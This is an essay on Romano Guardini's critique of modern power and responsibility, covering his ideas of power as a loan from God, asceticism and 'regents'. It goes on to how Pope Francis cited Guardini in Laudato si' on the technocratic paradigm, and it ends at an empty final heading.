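In *The Persistence of Christian Signs in a Secularized Society*, Guardini says that modern people prized personality, freedom, responsibility, dignity and mutual respect, and believed they had discovered these values themselves. He argues that the values had in fact begun to develop among the earliest Christians and had grown through the Middle Ages. He thought the values had been so weak because modern people kept them but denied the revelation they came from, which he calls a kind of dishonesty built into the modern world.

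Guardini's example is German classicism, the humane culture of Goethe's time. He calls it noble and beautiful, but says it lacked the final depth of truth because it denied revelation while drawing everywhere on revelation's effects. The next generation could not defend classicism's ideal of the human being against positivism, the view that only observable facts count as knowledge. He thinks a vacuum had opened long before the Nazis filled it with their own values.

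Guardini makes the argument more clearly in his 1965 lecture to the nursing sisters. He says that people naturally draw back from a stranger's trouble, because it threatens their own comfort, and help spontaneously only when the sufferer is one of their own. Most people would call the principle "there is a person in need, so I must help" natural, but he says that in the West the duty to help everyone came from Jesus, who told the story of the Good Samaritan and identified himself with the least important person. Modern people turned this duty into human rights and welfare organisations and forgot where it had come from. When the Nazis declared some lives unworthy of living, the principle no longer held.

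Guardini expected unbelievers to stop drawing on values whose basis they rejected, and to come to regard what remained of Christian morality as sentimental. Believers would lose the support of a Christian culture. He predicted that loneliness in faith would be terrible and that love would disappear from public life, though it would become more precious between one lonely person and another. He still found something to welcome in this, because the coming world would be hostile and dangerous but also "open and clean", and everyone would know where they stood.

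Even if Guardini is right about where the values began, they might still survive on their own, just as chemistry grew partly out of alchemy but no longer depends on it. Guardini would reply that a moral duty is different because people have to go on finding it convincing when it requires sacrifice. That is a reasonable point, but the history is less tidy than he makes it. More than nine in ten Germans still belonged to a Christian church when the war began, and Christian rulers had persecuted and enslaved people for centuries. He can say that membership is not faith, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. He also leaves Asia and Africa out of the lecture for lack of time, although a duty to strangers that arose there without Christianity would weaken his case.

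Events in the countries Guardini knew best have not supported his forecast so far. Churchgoing has fallen steeply in much of western Europe since 1950, but the welfare states and human rights laws remain. However, he said respect for the person could outlast faith "for a time" and set no date, so the forecast could still come true.

### Whether the argument about power needs the religious premise

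An atheist can accept most of the argument about power, including the claims that people mistook power for progress, that power can do harm, and that few people learn how to handle it. Seewald notes that Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and Martin Heidegger's criticism of technology expressed a similar scepticism at about the same time, and none of these philosophers argued from Christian revelation.

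Guardini sometimes wrote as if people outside the Church could help solve the problem. In "Culture as Work and Risk", another lecture in the Spanish collection, he recommends a habit of contemplation to decision-makers, which he says is not a specifically religious attitude. He also looks with hesitant hope to India, where Gandhi's example suggested that people might adopt all of science and technology and use it with a fuller humanity than the West had.

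Guardini relies more on faith when he explains what would make the training succeed. A person who has learned self-control still needs to know what to use power for, and Guardini thinks respect for every human being will fade unless people believe that God has called each of them. He makes a similar argument about the state. Alagna quotes him asking what happens to an oath when it no longer refers to God. Guardini answers that it then means only that the person swearing knows he will go to prison if he lies. He thinks people who no longer feel united from within have to be organised from outside, and he doubts they can live under compulsion for long.

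Alagna suggests that "God" in this argument could be replaced with the wider idea of something transcendent, a bond of real value beyond the group and its interests. Even this may be more than the argument needs. English courts have long accepted a solemn affirmation from witnesses who refuse to swear by God. Those witnesses presumably have reasons to be honest besides fear of prison, and may simply think that lying is wrong.

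Guardini's explanation of why people lack training in the use of power depends on his religious premise, as does his forecast. A reader who rejects both can still agree that people lack this training, but will then have to say what values it should teach and why anyone should keep to them under pressure.

### Was he too pessimistic?

The book's reputation for gloom began early. The editor of the English translation called it "the most somber book to come out of Germany since the Third Reich died", a line that Kirkus Reviews' *The End of the Modern World* (1956) repeats. The Kirkus reviewer, however, thought Guardini was rejecting both the progressive and the reactionary attitude and trying to face the facts. López Quintás (1963), in *El ocaso de la Edad Moderna*, said the book's title led several critics to read it too pessimistically, since the title names only the age that is ending, while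 Guardini also wrote about the one beginning.

More recent readers have had the same argument. The history teacher in the Catholic Education Resource Center's essay assigned the book to undergraduates. Most of them called it myopic and old-fashioned, and thought Guardini's logic would deprive people of even life-saving medical technology. The teacher rightly calls this a caricature, but says Guardini hoped for the revival of an age of faith, which is also doubtful. Guardini ruled out any return to the past in the Como letters, and he now expects the culture that the Church had preserved to decay along with other traditions.

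Seewald makes a better objection, that the book presents the modern age as a story of decline, with antiquity and the Middle Ages as flattering contrasts. Guardini had tried to guard against this by warning against romantic claims that one age was wholly Christian and the other wholly un-Christian. He said there was unbelief in the Middle Ages and full Christian faith in the modern age too. Greisch adds that Guardini did not share the cultural pessimism of Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*, and that, unlike many Catholic thinkers, he did not dispute the legitimacy of the modern age as such. These replies show that Guardini was not nostalgic, but they do not answer Seewald's complaint that he overlooked what modern people had achieved in law and politics.

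Guardini based his hope on God and on what individuals might become, not on the age going well. He asked above all for a serious search for truth and for the courage to resist public opinion and slogans. The American Conservative's *Romano Guardini's Vision* quotes a 1998 foreword in which the priest and writer Richard John Neuhaus said that the real issue is what you do once you know that the glass is empty. Someone without Guardini's faith may find this hope rather bleak.

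Theologians have also argued about whether Guardini rejected the secular world altogether. Bissoli (2025), in *«Il nostro mare ci sta di nuovo aperto innanzi»*, responds to Rosino Gibellini, who thought Guardini's 1950 book declared secularisation illegitimate because it was anti-Christian. Gibellini preferred the theologian Friedrich Gogarten's view that Christian faith had started secularisation, which was legitimate as long as it stayed connected to those origins. Bissoli defends Guardini with his unpublished manuscripts on Nietzsche, which treat atheism as a reaction to a false image of God that can therefore help believers purify their faith. She also cites *The Spirit of the Liturgy* (1918), where he objected only to a one-sided and lasting dominance of will over knowledge. The Italian translator left out those qualifications, which made him sound more hostile to the modern age than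 he was. The manuscripts and the 1918 book support her view of Guardini's thought as a whole, but the 1950 book is harsher than either, and someone who had read only that book could reasonably get the same impression as Gibellini.

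## What did Guardini mean by power, and what did he think could govern it?

In *The End of the Modern World*, Guardini said that people had no training in the use of power, but he said little about what that training would be. He took up that question a year later in *Die Macht* (translated into English as *Power and Responsibility*, 1961), which he subtitled an attempt to point the way. He argued that people can govern power only if they accept that they must answer for it and have learned to rule themselves. He said much less about laws and constitutions.

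### The definition in three cases

A flood has force but not power in Guardini's sense, because it has no awareness or will. People can still exercise power through a flood by choosing to release it. In June 1938, Chinese Nationalist commanders ordered troops to break the dykes of the Yellow River to slow the Japanese army, and several hundred thousand Chinese civilians died.

*Guardini's View of Power* (1962), an article prompted by *Die Macht*, defines power simply as the capacity to realise goals. By that definition a beaver has power, since it seems to have some awareness and a goal when it finds a leak in its dam and plugs it with mud. But according to Seewald, Guardini held that power presupposes spirit (*Geist*), the human ability to step out of the immediate course of nature and act on it freely. A beaver presumably can't ask itself whether the valley would be better without a dam,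 so it wouldn't have power in Guardini's sense.

Many biologists would now draw this line less sharply, since chimpanzees form alliances and plan some of what they do. But Guardini needs the distinction mainly for his account of responsibility, where it is easier to defend. In 1386, a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow executed for killing a child. The trial seems absurd today because a pig cannot answer for what it has done. Whether an AI agent could is an open question.

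An official who signs a deportation order uses less energy than the beaver. The police and the train drivers supply the energy, and he directs it towards a goal by signing. He knew what the order was for and could have left it unsigned, though he may say that his minister chose the goal and that other people will carry it out. But if he signs forty such orders a day without reading them, he is so faintly aware of what he is doing that the definition seems to fail just where Guardini most wants to apply it. The best answer is that the official has let other people use his signature, and Guardini counts allowing something as a human act.

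Šokčević's *Filozofija moći Romana Guardinija* (2015) compares this definition with two better-known ones. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the likelihood that a person or group will impose their will despite resistance. The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that power belongs only to people acting together. Guardini's definition is broader than either because it covers a chemist working alone, without resistance or authorisation from others. He thought that people get a sense of power from everything they make, own or enjoy, and even from understanding something.

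Guardini's concept of power covers both a judge's ruling and a policeman's baton. This breadth is a drawback, because people obey the two for quite different reasons. Greisch says that a philosopher who analyses power needs at least four concepts: power, authority, dominion and violence.

### Why someone must answer for it

In Seewald's reconstruction, responsibility follows from the freedom of the will that directs a power. The person could have chosen another end or other means, so he must answer for the ones he chose.

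Guardini's concept of power makes "there is no power without responsibility" almost true by definition, because without a free person only energy is left. It also explains why he distrusted anyone who described human acts as natural forces. Šokčević reports that Guardini found this tendency in Nazism, in Marxist materialism and in the economic and technical processes of his time. He found a subtler version in Nietzsche, who kept the individual's initiative but placed the individual beyond good and evil, as one more outlet for nature's energies.

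Guardini also described how this feels to the person acting. Mosto, in *El poder*, quotes a passage in which a person no longer feels that the action begins with him, so he does not feel responsible for it. It seems to pass through him, and he feels like one element in a larger whole. Hemrick, in *Guardini's thought seen in Laudato Si'*, quotes Guardini on "a progressive cooling of the heart", an indifference to people and things, with excitement as a common substitute for feeling.

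Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, pleaded for his life in 1962, saying he had been a mere instrument of his leaders. His plea sounds like the passage Mosto quotes, but Eichmann had been a committed and ambitious Nazi, and after the war he boasted about his work. Šokčević distinguishes people who sink into a system out of apathy from those who obey it eagerly because it serves their own purposes. Both may say they were only parts of a machine, but the second group will often be lying.

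When enough people think of themselves in this way, power appears to act by itself. Guardini says it then develops from the logic of scientific questions, technical problems and political tensions. For example, one laboratory's result leads to another experiment, a rival government hears of it and funds its own, and nobody decides on the programme as a whole. But for Guardini, the people who approved each budget remain answerable. He also warns them that a deed affects the person who does it. In Šokčević's paraphrase, it fills the doer before it reaches its object.

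Guardini called power that nobody answers for "demonic", a word that Šokčević admits can sound trite. He starts from the principle that every being has a master. Natural things belong to God and follow his laws. When people take something from nature and use it, it has to belong to a person who will answer for it. If no one will, something else takes charge of it, so it does not go back to being neutral material.

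Most of this makes sense without demons. If a government sets up a secret police force and then stops supervising it, the officers will arrest whomever they need to in order to protect their careers and fill their quotas. The result can look planned even if no one planned it. Guardini also meant the word in its religious sense, and said that only revelation could describe what such power becomes. This risks giving people an excuse, since they could blame demons as easily as they blame "the system". He avoids that risk only because, in his account, demons take over a place that people have abandoned.

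### Dominion as a loan

Guardini holds that the official must answer to God, even if his minister, his colleagues and the courts all approve of what he signs. He bases this on Genesis. In the extracts in Oasis' *Power as Obedience*, he starts from the verses in which God makes human beings in his own image and puts them in command of the fish, the birds and the cattle. Guardini takes the two statements together and concludes that the natural likeness to God consists in the capacity for power and the rule that comes from it. He therefore regards exercising power as a necessary part of being human. Other theologians have found the likeness in reason or in the ability to love.

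Guardini calls this power a loan, held "in fief". A medieval vassal had real authority over his land, but he held it from a lord, owed service for it and could forfeit it. People likewise rule the earth by God's grace and must answer to him for how they do it, so ruling is a form of obedience. In this view, Genesis does not make people owners of the earth. A nonbeliever could say that the official must answer to the people he deports, but would then need another reason why their claim outweighs the law.

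Guardini reads the story of the forbidden fruit as a test of how people would use power. The serpent portrays God as a jealous rival who is afraid that Adam and Eve will become like him. They believe the serpent and claim to rule in their own right. Guardini says they keep their power but lose the order in which it had been a service. From then on, people no longer accept that they have to answer to anyone for how they use their power.

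This complicates the history in *The End of the Modern World*. If the disorder is as old as humanity, the Middle Ages had it too, and modern people cannot have caused it. Guardini can still say that they have built far more dangerous tools with which to act on it, and that they prefer not to notice it.

Guardini grants that the sages of all great cultures understood the danger of power and taught rulers moderation and justice. He thinks their advice could only maintain a limited order within a disordered life. The Christian answer is humility, and he knows that many readers will see this as weakness, as Nietzsche did. He concedes that some Christians have practised humility in a way that fits Nietzsche's description.

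Guardini says that true humility is a virtue of the strong, and that God showed it first. In Paul's letter to the Philippians, Christ has the form of God but empties himself and takes the form of a slave. Guardini adds examples from the Gospels, where Jesus belongs to no ruling group, picks companions of no obvious ability and accepts a shameful death. Jesus does all of this freely, holding back a power that he has, which someone without power cannot do.

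Guardini then asks whether Christ has overcome the destructiveness of power in history, and admits that the question isn't easy to answer. He answers that the arrangements of the world have not changed once and for all, but that a new beginning is always open to each person and each age. This gives Christians a model to follow, though it doesn't show that humility restrains power in practice.

### Training people to govern themselves

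*Muss der zukünftige Mensch durch Askese sein Selbst überwinden?* (2018), a debate in a German philosophy journal, reprints the passage where Guardini describes the person he hopes for. This person can control both nature and his own power, making that power serve the meaning of human life and work. Guardini calls him a "regent", which suits his view of power as a loan. The aim, in a line the LMU article quotes, is to fit power into life so that people can use it and remain human.

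Guardini calls the portrait utopian and admits that it is hard to be more precise without fantasising. But he distinguishes idle utopias from those that sketch what is coming, and adds that people can only search for what they can already partly imagine. He never turned the sketch into a system, and in 1964 he still called a short text "Questions on the Problem of Power" (discussed in Nicoletti 2021).

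The first part of the training is asceticism, the deliberate practice of self-restraint. Guardini believes that human drives are disordered and that people must master them. He calls faith in a naturally good human nature cowardice, because it lets people ignore the evil in themselves. A person who can't refuse an impulse can't direct power either, because the impulse will determine how they use it. For the same reason, Guardini thinks that real command, which rests on valid authority, and real obedience, which rests on recognising that authority, both require self-mastery. An officer who gives an order out of rage and a soldier who carries it out from fear are both giving in to impulse.

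Self-mastery is not enough, however, because a ruthless commander may have plenty of it. The Distributist Review notes that Nietzsche's superman would also gain power over his power, but only to let it flourish without constraint. Guardini's asceticism has to aim at service as well as self-mastery. Berg's *Are We Listening?* quotes Guardini as saying that "inwardly accepted suffering transforms the sufferer" and that growth depends on freely offered sacrifice. For a minister, that sacrifice might mean dropping a popular but unjust policy and losing the next election. Advice to accept suffering is worse when the minister gives it to the people he governs, because their patience then helps him keep his office.

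In the same debate, the philosopher Antonio Lucci argues against Guardini that asceticism need not mean overcoming oneself. The Greek word meant exercise, and Lucci thinks people have no fixed self to overcome but make themselves through what they practise. He also worries that talk of overcoming the self can lead to schemes for engineering better humans. The two might recommend similar exercises for daily life, but they disagree about whether the exercises must resist something bad in people. The history of Guardini's own country seems to support Guardini on this.

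The second part is contemplation. In *The Spirit of the Liturgy*, which Mosto quotes, Guardini complained that the modern world had put action before understanding, like Goethe's Faust, who rewrites the opening of John's Gospel as "In the beginning was the Deed". Guardini says the will can act and create but cannot see, so people who are always changing things never learn what those things are or need. Mosto explains that, for Guardini, a person who looks at something patiently begins to recognise its worth and feel responsible for it.

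*The question of technology as power in Romano Guardini* quotes his practical reason for recommending contemplation to decision-makers, which is that they need enough inner distance from slogans, propaganda and convention to take a stand against them. This might help the official with his forty papers, but it would not guarantee a good decision. The emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote part of his *Meditations* on campaign, and under his rule the authorities at Lyon put Christians to death.

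The third part is education. *La ascesis y la resiliencia* (Fayos Febrer, 2022) points out that asceticism is central to Guardini's view of it, although educators now hardly mention asceticism. Guardini wanted young people to think and judge for themselves and distrust ready-made recipes. He wanted adults to ask basic questions again, such as what work is for and how obedience can go together with freedom. He also said that power over power requires someone who can grasp what is happening elsewhere and feel responsible for it. That is probably his best answer to the problem of the bomber crew, who never see the people below.

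At the end of *Die Macht*, Guardini gives the simple advice that people should do each thing as its truth requires and not let selfishness, laziness or cowardice stop them. He believed that acting this way would eventually take them to where the affairs of the age are decided. He may be right about a few people in the right posts, but he does not show how enough of them would reach those posts.

### Ellul and non-power

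Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French Protestant who wrote about technology and theology, made renunciation central to his thinking about power. As Singbo explains, Ellul distinguished between power, powerlessness and non-power, which means being able to do something and choosing not to. A country with no uranium and no physicists is powerless to build a nuclear weapon, while one that has both and chooses not to build it is practising non-power. Ellul's model was Jesus, who told Pilate that his men would have fought for him if his kingdom were of this world. Ellul also argued that development cannot be infinite in a finite world, so people have to set limits.

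Singbo emphasises how much Guardini and Ellul agree, and both regard restraint as a kind of strength. But Guardini believed that God had told people to rule the earth, so for him giving up a power is only one of the things a good ruler may have to do. Whoever gives up a power is also responsible for that choice, whether it is a state giving up a weapon or an AI developer pausing its work. Ellul asked people to renounce destructive power in particular, but he also thought that the good and bad effects of technology could not be separated, so it is hard to know which powers he would have kept.

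Guardini treated even non-violence as a form of power. In a 1962 lecture that Mosto quotes, he said that Gandhi had disarmed British colonial power by demanding freedom while completely refusing to use force, which made his opponents choose between brutality and dignity. The method depends on opponents being reluctant to act brutally in public, which was mostly not true of the Nazis, under whom Guardini had lived.

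### Character and law

Guardini's writing on institutions is mainly about their effects on people. Seewald quotes his complaint that families, kinship and working groups no longer support the town and the state, so that people come to look like a shapeless multitude. Concern for what works then replaces norms that protect the person. Guardini also asks his readers to imagine an insurance system that covers every misfortune. He suspects it would place people's lives under guardianship and weaken their confidence and readiness for the unexpected. The man who lost his temper at Lake Como might have objected that people who could lose everything in one bad winter had little freedom to begin with.

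An obvious objection is that Guardini trusts character where law is needed. George Washington practised power over power when he declined to seek a third term as president, and later presidents kept to two terms until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. In 1951, the year *Die Macht* appeared, the Americans added the two-term limit to their constitution, so it no longer depended on a president's restraint. Through such a law, a people exercises power over power in advance, and Guardini could have made room for it without changing his definition.

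Guardini's best reply is the example of Germany. According to Šokčević, he pointed out that violence and deceit had triumphed there over a carefully designed order that honoured justice, human dignity and free speech, and that this did not happen in a time of anarchy. The German constitution of 1919 guaranteed civil rights, but in February 1933 the president suspended them under an emergency article of the same constitution. A month later, parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it. The Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, the Catholic Centre Party voted in favour, and only the 94 Social Democrats present voted against.

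Guardini was therefore right that laws fail when the people who should defend them give way. But the drafters of the 1949 West German constitution, who had seen the same events, also drew a legal conclusion. They barred amendments affecting the principle of human dignity and provided for a constitutional court. Guardini's account also needs legal safeguards like these.

Law also matters because the language of service is easy to abuse. Seewald says people in the Catholic Church often claim that it has no power, only service. Anyone who criticises a bishop's power then seems to be the one obsessed with power. Seewald thinks Guardini's idea is valuable as a standard for judging rulers, including the Church's, but protects them from criticism when they use it to describe themselves. In a press report that accompanies Budde (2021), Markus Vogt, a Catholic social ethicist in Munich, therefore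 calls for lay people to share in decisions at every level of the Church and for more power to pass to its lower levels.

### Can a democracy have regents?

Guardini's hope for people fit to rule recalls Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern. Karl Popper had attacked this idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), arguing that instead of asking "who should rule?", people should ask how to organise politics so that bad rulers can do little harm. Guardini offers no procedure for choosing his regents or for removing one who has deceived everybody. He says that true obedience involves recognising valid authority, but a citizen may not recognise an authority as valid. Greisch treats criticism as the counterpart of authority, and Guardini's sketch needs a clearer place for it.

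Some of Guardini's admirers make the worry more pressing. Šokčević, giving his own view rather than Guardini's, calls progressive democracy more insidious than Nazism and communism because it hides behind tolerance. This claim is indefensible, since people in a democracy can publish such opinions and vote the government out.

Guardini himself can be read in a more democratic way. He thought everyone exercises power, so a voter, a nurse and a foreman need the training as much as a minister does. He says that all who are willing may share in Christ's attitude to power, and he wanted the young to judge for themselves, which suggests he did not want obedient subjects. His theology also leaves no room for a political saviour. Gerl-Falkovitz (2018) shows that his writing on Christ as the only Lord contains a diagnosis of totalitarian regimes, which used symbols and borrowed religious meanings to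 direct people towards a single power.

This reading fits most of what Guardini wrote, and a democrat could accept his account of self-mastery fairly easily. But a regent who expects to answer to God must also answer to the people he governs while he is still in office, and they need elections, courts and a free press to hold him accountable.

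## How did Pope Francis take up the diagnosis in Laudato Si'?

When Francis quoted Guardini in 2015, popes had been making much the same complaint for 45 years. Paul VI, in *Visit of Pope Paul VI to the FAO on the 25th Anniversary* (1970), told the United Nations' food agency that people had taken millennia to learn to dominate the earth, and that the hour had come for man to "dominate his domination", a phrase very close to Guardini's "power over power". John Paul II, in *Redemptor Hominis* (1979), wrote that the development of technology demands a proportional development of morals, but that moral development unfortunately seemed to be "always left behind".

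In *Spe Salvi* (2007), Benedict XVI called technical progress without ethical formation a threat. He suggested that this formation lags because people can accumulate inventions but not moral decisions, which each free generation has to make afresh. If he is right, Guardini's history of the modern age is not needed to explain the gap. Benedict's *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) described a "technocratic cultural perspective" in which people equate truth with what is possible. It also observed that technical know-how benefits those who possess it, while little changes for the peoples who live in its shadow.

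None of these passages names Guardini, so Francis could have stated the diagnosis without him. But he had spent years studying Guardini's work.

### Bergoglio's thesis

In 1986 Jorge Bergoglio, the future Pope Francis, went to Germany to work on a doctorate. He had just stepped down as rector of the Colegio Máximo, the Jesuit college in Buenos Aires. De Gaál says the plan never materialised, but according to Crux (2017) Bergoglio worked intensively on his thesis for at least four years. During that time the Argentine Jesuits were quarrelling over his leadership, and he became a bishop in 1992 without having presented the thesis.

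Francis studied Guardini's *Der Gegensatz* (1925), which argues that life is made up of pairs of opposites, such as form and fullness, or the individual and the whole. Neither side can absorb the other, and people live well by keeping both in tension. Guardini distinguishes these pairs from contradictions, such as good and evil, between which people have to choose.

The Italian philosopher Massimo Borghesi, in *El modelo de la polaridad*, connects this with Argentina's troubles in the 1970s. Bergoglio did not want the Jesuits to split between supporters of the military and supporters of the revolutionary guerrillas, and he asked them to work for the unity of a divided people. In *L'influenza de la Dialectique des "exercices spirituels" de Saint Ignace de Loyola*, Borghesi adds that Bergoglio had learned to think in opposites much earlier, from the French Jesuit Gaston Fessard. Guardini's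 philosophy, which he came to in 1986, gave him a fuller account of what he already believed.

Francis later said he drew on the thesis for part of *Evangelii Gaudium* (2013), his first major document as sole author. That part contains four principles for social life, including "realities are more important than ideas", and all four appear again in *Laudato si'*. *Der Gegensatz* is not about technology, and the encyclical doesn't cite it. The thesis explains why Francis knew and trusted Guardini, but he took the diagnosis from a different book.

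### The eight citations

*Laudato si'* cites *The End of the Modern World* eight times in its footnotes, across five paragraphs, though some readers have counted only five or six citations. Six are in chapter three, on the human roots of the ecological crisis, and two are in chapter six, on education and spirituality.

All eight references to Guardini's book are to pages 55 to 83 of the English edition. Francis therefore quotes nothing from Guardini's history of the Middle Ages or from the closing pages about the loneliness of faith. He borrows the part of the book that an unbeliever can most easily accept, which suits a letter he addresses to every person on the planet.

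Francis states the diagnosis in paragraph 105, where three of the encyclical's notes cite Guardini. He first draws on Guardini's description of the belief that more power is always progress. He then repeats Guardini's claim that modern people have not been trained to use power well. Finally, he quotes Guardini's warning that the risk of misuse grows daily, and his complaint that people never think of power in terms of "the responsibility of choice which is inherent in freedom".

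Francis changes Guardini's argument slightly as he quotes it. Guardini had put the lag in responsibility, awareness and character first, and the lack of training second. Francis reverses the order and says that people lack training because responsibility, values and conscience have not developed, although one would expect the lack of training to be a cause as well as an effect. He also replaces awareness and character with values and conscience, which ties Guardini's point to Catholic moral teaching, where conscience has a settled place. But leaving out character loses something, since a person can judge rightly that an order is wrong and still be too weak to refuse it.

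The rest of the paragraph is in Francis's own words. He says that our freedom fades when we hand it over to the unconscious, immediate needs, self-interest and violence. Guardini's similar list included demons, which Francis leaves out. Francis adds that every age tends to have little awareness of its own limits, so the modern failure looks like a severe case of a common one.

The fourth and fifth citations, in paragraph 108, concern motives. Guardini says that technology advances "neither for profit nor for the well-being of the human race", and that the real motive is power, a lordship over everything. To gain it, man takes hold of the bare elements of nature and of human nature. Francis uses these lines to support his view that technology draws everything into its own logic and leaves people less room to decide. In the next paragraph, however, he says that the economy accepts every technical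 advance with a view to profit. Both explanations can be true, since a company may buy a machine to make money while the engineers who designed it wanted mastery. But they suggest different remedies, because a tax or a change of ownership can alter what is profitable but would do little about a desire for lordship.

In paragraph 115, Francis quotes Guardini's lines about nature as a cold body of facts to describe modern anthropocentrism, the habit of putting human beings at the centre of everything. Guardini had attributed this view only to people who had lost the modern age's trust in nature. He distinguished them from people who still had that trust, but Francis treats the two groups as one.

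Paragraph 203 is the only one of the five that names Guardini in the text itself. Francis credits him with foreseeing compulsive consumerism and quotes his lines about mass man's ready acceptance of gadgets. Guardini was writing about conformity, of which shopping is only one example. He worried more about mass man as a member of an organisation than as a consumer, who is a more familiar and less frightening figure.

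Francis last cites Guardini in paragraph 219, while arguing that individuals cannot solve social problems by adding up their good deeds. He quotes Guardini's view that "the work of dominating the world" needs a union of skills and a different attitude. This is the strangest of the citations, because Francis had earlier criticised Christians for handing on a vision of mastery over the world, and the quotation takes such mastery for granted. It comes from Guardini's hopeful pages on mass man, where he expected people who had given up individualism to be capable of great common work. Francis keeps the hope for common work but directs it towards the care of the earth.

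### The technocratic paradigm

After stating the diagnosis, Francis says that "the basic problem goes even deeper". He calls this deeper problem the technocratic paradigm, a term he used again in *Laudate Deum* (2023). A paradigm here is a pattern that people apply to everything, often without noticing.

In this pattern, a person stands outside an object, studies it by logical and rational procedures, and gradually gains control of it. Francis says the experimental method is already "a technique of possession, mastery and transformation". People who think this way treat whatever is in front of them as formless and try to extract everything they can from it. He grants that people have always intervened in nature, but says that for a long time they worked with what things themselves allowed. Guardini drew much the same contrast between the sailing boat and the motorboat at Lake Como, though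 Francis doesn't cite those letters. Francis also complains of drab apartment blocks, much as Guardini complained of the concrete house in Padua.

Scientists can use this procedure on a virus to produce a vaccine. Problems arise when people make the method and aims of science their model for understanding everything, including one another. A government might then treat old people's loneliness as a demand for devices. Francis adds that the paradigm makes it easy to believe in unlimited growth, because people who see the earth as material for their use forget that it is finite.

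Francis's discussion of genetically modified cereals shows how he thinks people should judge a technology. He accepts that there is no conclusive proof that these crops harm human health, and that they have brought economic growth to some regions. But he also judges them by what happens to the land. In many places, he says, it has ended up with a few owners, while small producers have become temporary labourers or moved to poor districts in the cities. He adds that infertile seeds would make farmers still more dependent on large companies. He wants a debate that includes farmers, consumers, scientists and people who live near sprayed fields, but does not call for a ban.

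Francis asks a good question, but his evidence is thin. He bases the claim about small producers on a 2005 document from a commission of Argentine bishops, and Argentina's huge soya estates are not typical of every country. Millions of Indian farmers, for example, grow genetically modified cotton on small plots. Whether a crop drives out smallholders probably depends heavily on land law and credit, which tends to support his view that a technology has to be judged together with the society that uses it.

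Guardini asks whether anyone will take responsibility for power, while Francis asks how those who hold it see the things and people under their control. Guardini also held that power can serve good or evil, depending on the will that directs it. Francis says that the products of technology are not neutral, because they create a framework that shapes how people live, often to suit the interests of powerful groups. In a city built for cars, for example, a resident with perfect self-control may still have to drive to work. Francis would want drivers to learn self-control, as Guardini would, but he would also ask who decided to build the city that way.

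Blaming a paradigm for a poisoned river can excuse the managers of the chemical plant that poisoned it, a danger Guardini understood well. Francis reduces this danger by mentioning powerful groups, but in chapter three he names no company or present-day government. He is also not quite consistent about whether people can escape the paradigm. He calls it "inconceivable" nowadays to use technology as a mere instrument, but a few paragraphs later he says that we have the freedom to limit and direct it. His example is cooperatives of small producers that adopt cleaner methods and live less wastefully. Perhaps he means that most people cannot imagine an alternative, although some are already practising one.

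### Owners, workers and the poor

Guardini usually wrote about "man" and his power, whereas Francis asks, "In whose hands does all this power lie". He says it is extremely risky for a small part of humanity to have it. Later he says that consumers only believe they are free, and that the people who really are free belong to the minority with economic and financial power. Guardini had thought that even the leaders of a mass society were mass men, who fitted into the system like everyone else. Francis's version is easier to check, because researchers can find out who owns the patents, the land and the banks. Guardini's may better explain why directors of large companies so often say they had no choice.

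Francis also criticizes finance, which hardly appears in Guardini's account of power. He writes that it "overwhelms the real economy" and that governments failed to learn the lessons of the global financial crisis. He also objects to companies that cut costs by replacing workers with machines, because mass layoffs destroy the trust and respect for rules that any economy needs, and because he regards work as part of the meaning of life. He therefore thinks financial help for the poor should be provisional, and that the larger aim should be to let them live by their work.

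Climate change gives Francis a new example of what Guardini described, power for which nobody seems to answer. Billions of people burn fuel for ordinary reasons, without intending to warm the planet, and the harm comes from the total. Francis adds that the worst effects will probably fall on developing countries, where many of the poor live by farming, fishing and forestry and have little else to fall back on. The people who suffer most have therefore had the least use of the power. In *Die Macht*, Guardini had said that people must answer to God for what they do with the earth. Francis agrees, but in his letter they must also answer to the poor who are harmed.

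The man who argued with Guardini at Lake Como would object that factories had fed his neighbours, and industrial growth has since fed far more people. Between 1990 and 2015, the share of humanity in extreme poverty fell from more than a third to about a tenth. Much of that fall was in China, which industrialised rapidly and with terrible pollution. Francis expresses gratitude for technical progress but says almost nothing about its role in reducing poverty. Still, the objection doesn't refute his claim about markets. He says only that the market *by itself* cannot guarantee human development and the inclusion of the poor, and China's government did a great deal besides letting markets work.

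Francis also applies the argument to human embryos. He finds it troubling that some ecological movements demand limits on scientific research but drop that demand when scientists experiment on embryos. People who do not accept the Church's view of the embryo will not be persuaded, because they deny that the cases are alike. He ends the chapter by saying that a technology severed from ethics will not easily limit its own power.

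### From rulers to households

Francis says that humanity has entered a new era and stands at a crossroads, and that people no longer trust blindly in a better future. But he doesn't retell Guardini's story of three ages, and his diagnosis is nearly as strong without it.

Francis also places some of the blame on Christians, whereas Guardini traced the weakness of modern values to the denial of Christian revelation. Francis says that an inadequate presentation of Christian teaching about human beings led to a wrong idea of their relationship with the world, which made caring for nature seem like something for the faint-hearted.

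Francis says that "dominion" over the earth should be understood as responsible stewardship. This is close to Guardini's idea of power as a loan, but it sounds much less like a command to rule. Guardini had said that people's natural likeness to God consists in their capacity for power. The American philosopher Michael Hanby, in *The Gospel of Creation and the Technocratic Paradigm* (2015), cites a contrary comment by Joseph Ratzinger, who held that dominion over the world is a consequence of the likeness to God and not its content. This would mean that people who control nothing are still as much like God as anyone else.

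The largest omission is Guardini's education for rule. Guardini hoped for "regents" with the self-mastery to command and obey. In chapter six Francis also recommends self-restraint, but his examples are putting on warmer clothes when one could afford more heating, car-pooling, separating rubbish, cooking only what people will eat and turning off lights. He wants families to teach children to say thank you and to control their aggression and greed. He borrows Orthodox Patriarch Bartholomew's description of asceticism as learning to give and not simply to give up.

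These habits are sensible but mostly for people with little power. If a small minority controls the dangerous technologies, as Francis says, that minority most needs the training. He sees part of the problem and argues that consumers can put pressure on the powerful through boycotts, because companies change when they lose money. A boycott can work on a clothing brand, but it is much harder to boycott a weapons laboratory, which doesn't sell to the public. Guardini at least tried to describe how a minister or an officer should learn to use power.

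Francis relies more on law than Guardini did. He wants institutions that can penalize environmental damage, and much of chapter five concerns national policy and international agreements. He agrees with Guardini that laws are not enough when people have no inner reason to keep them, and points to countries with clear laws protecting forests where the authorities watch people break them. Still, his reliance on law makes up for a weakness in Guardini's account, since a factory owner with a poor conscience may still obey an inspector.

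### Does Francis read Guardini rightly?

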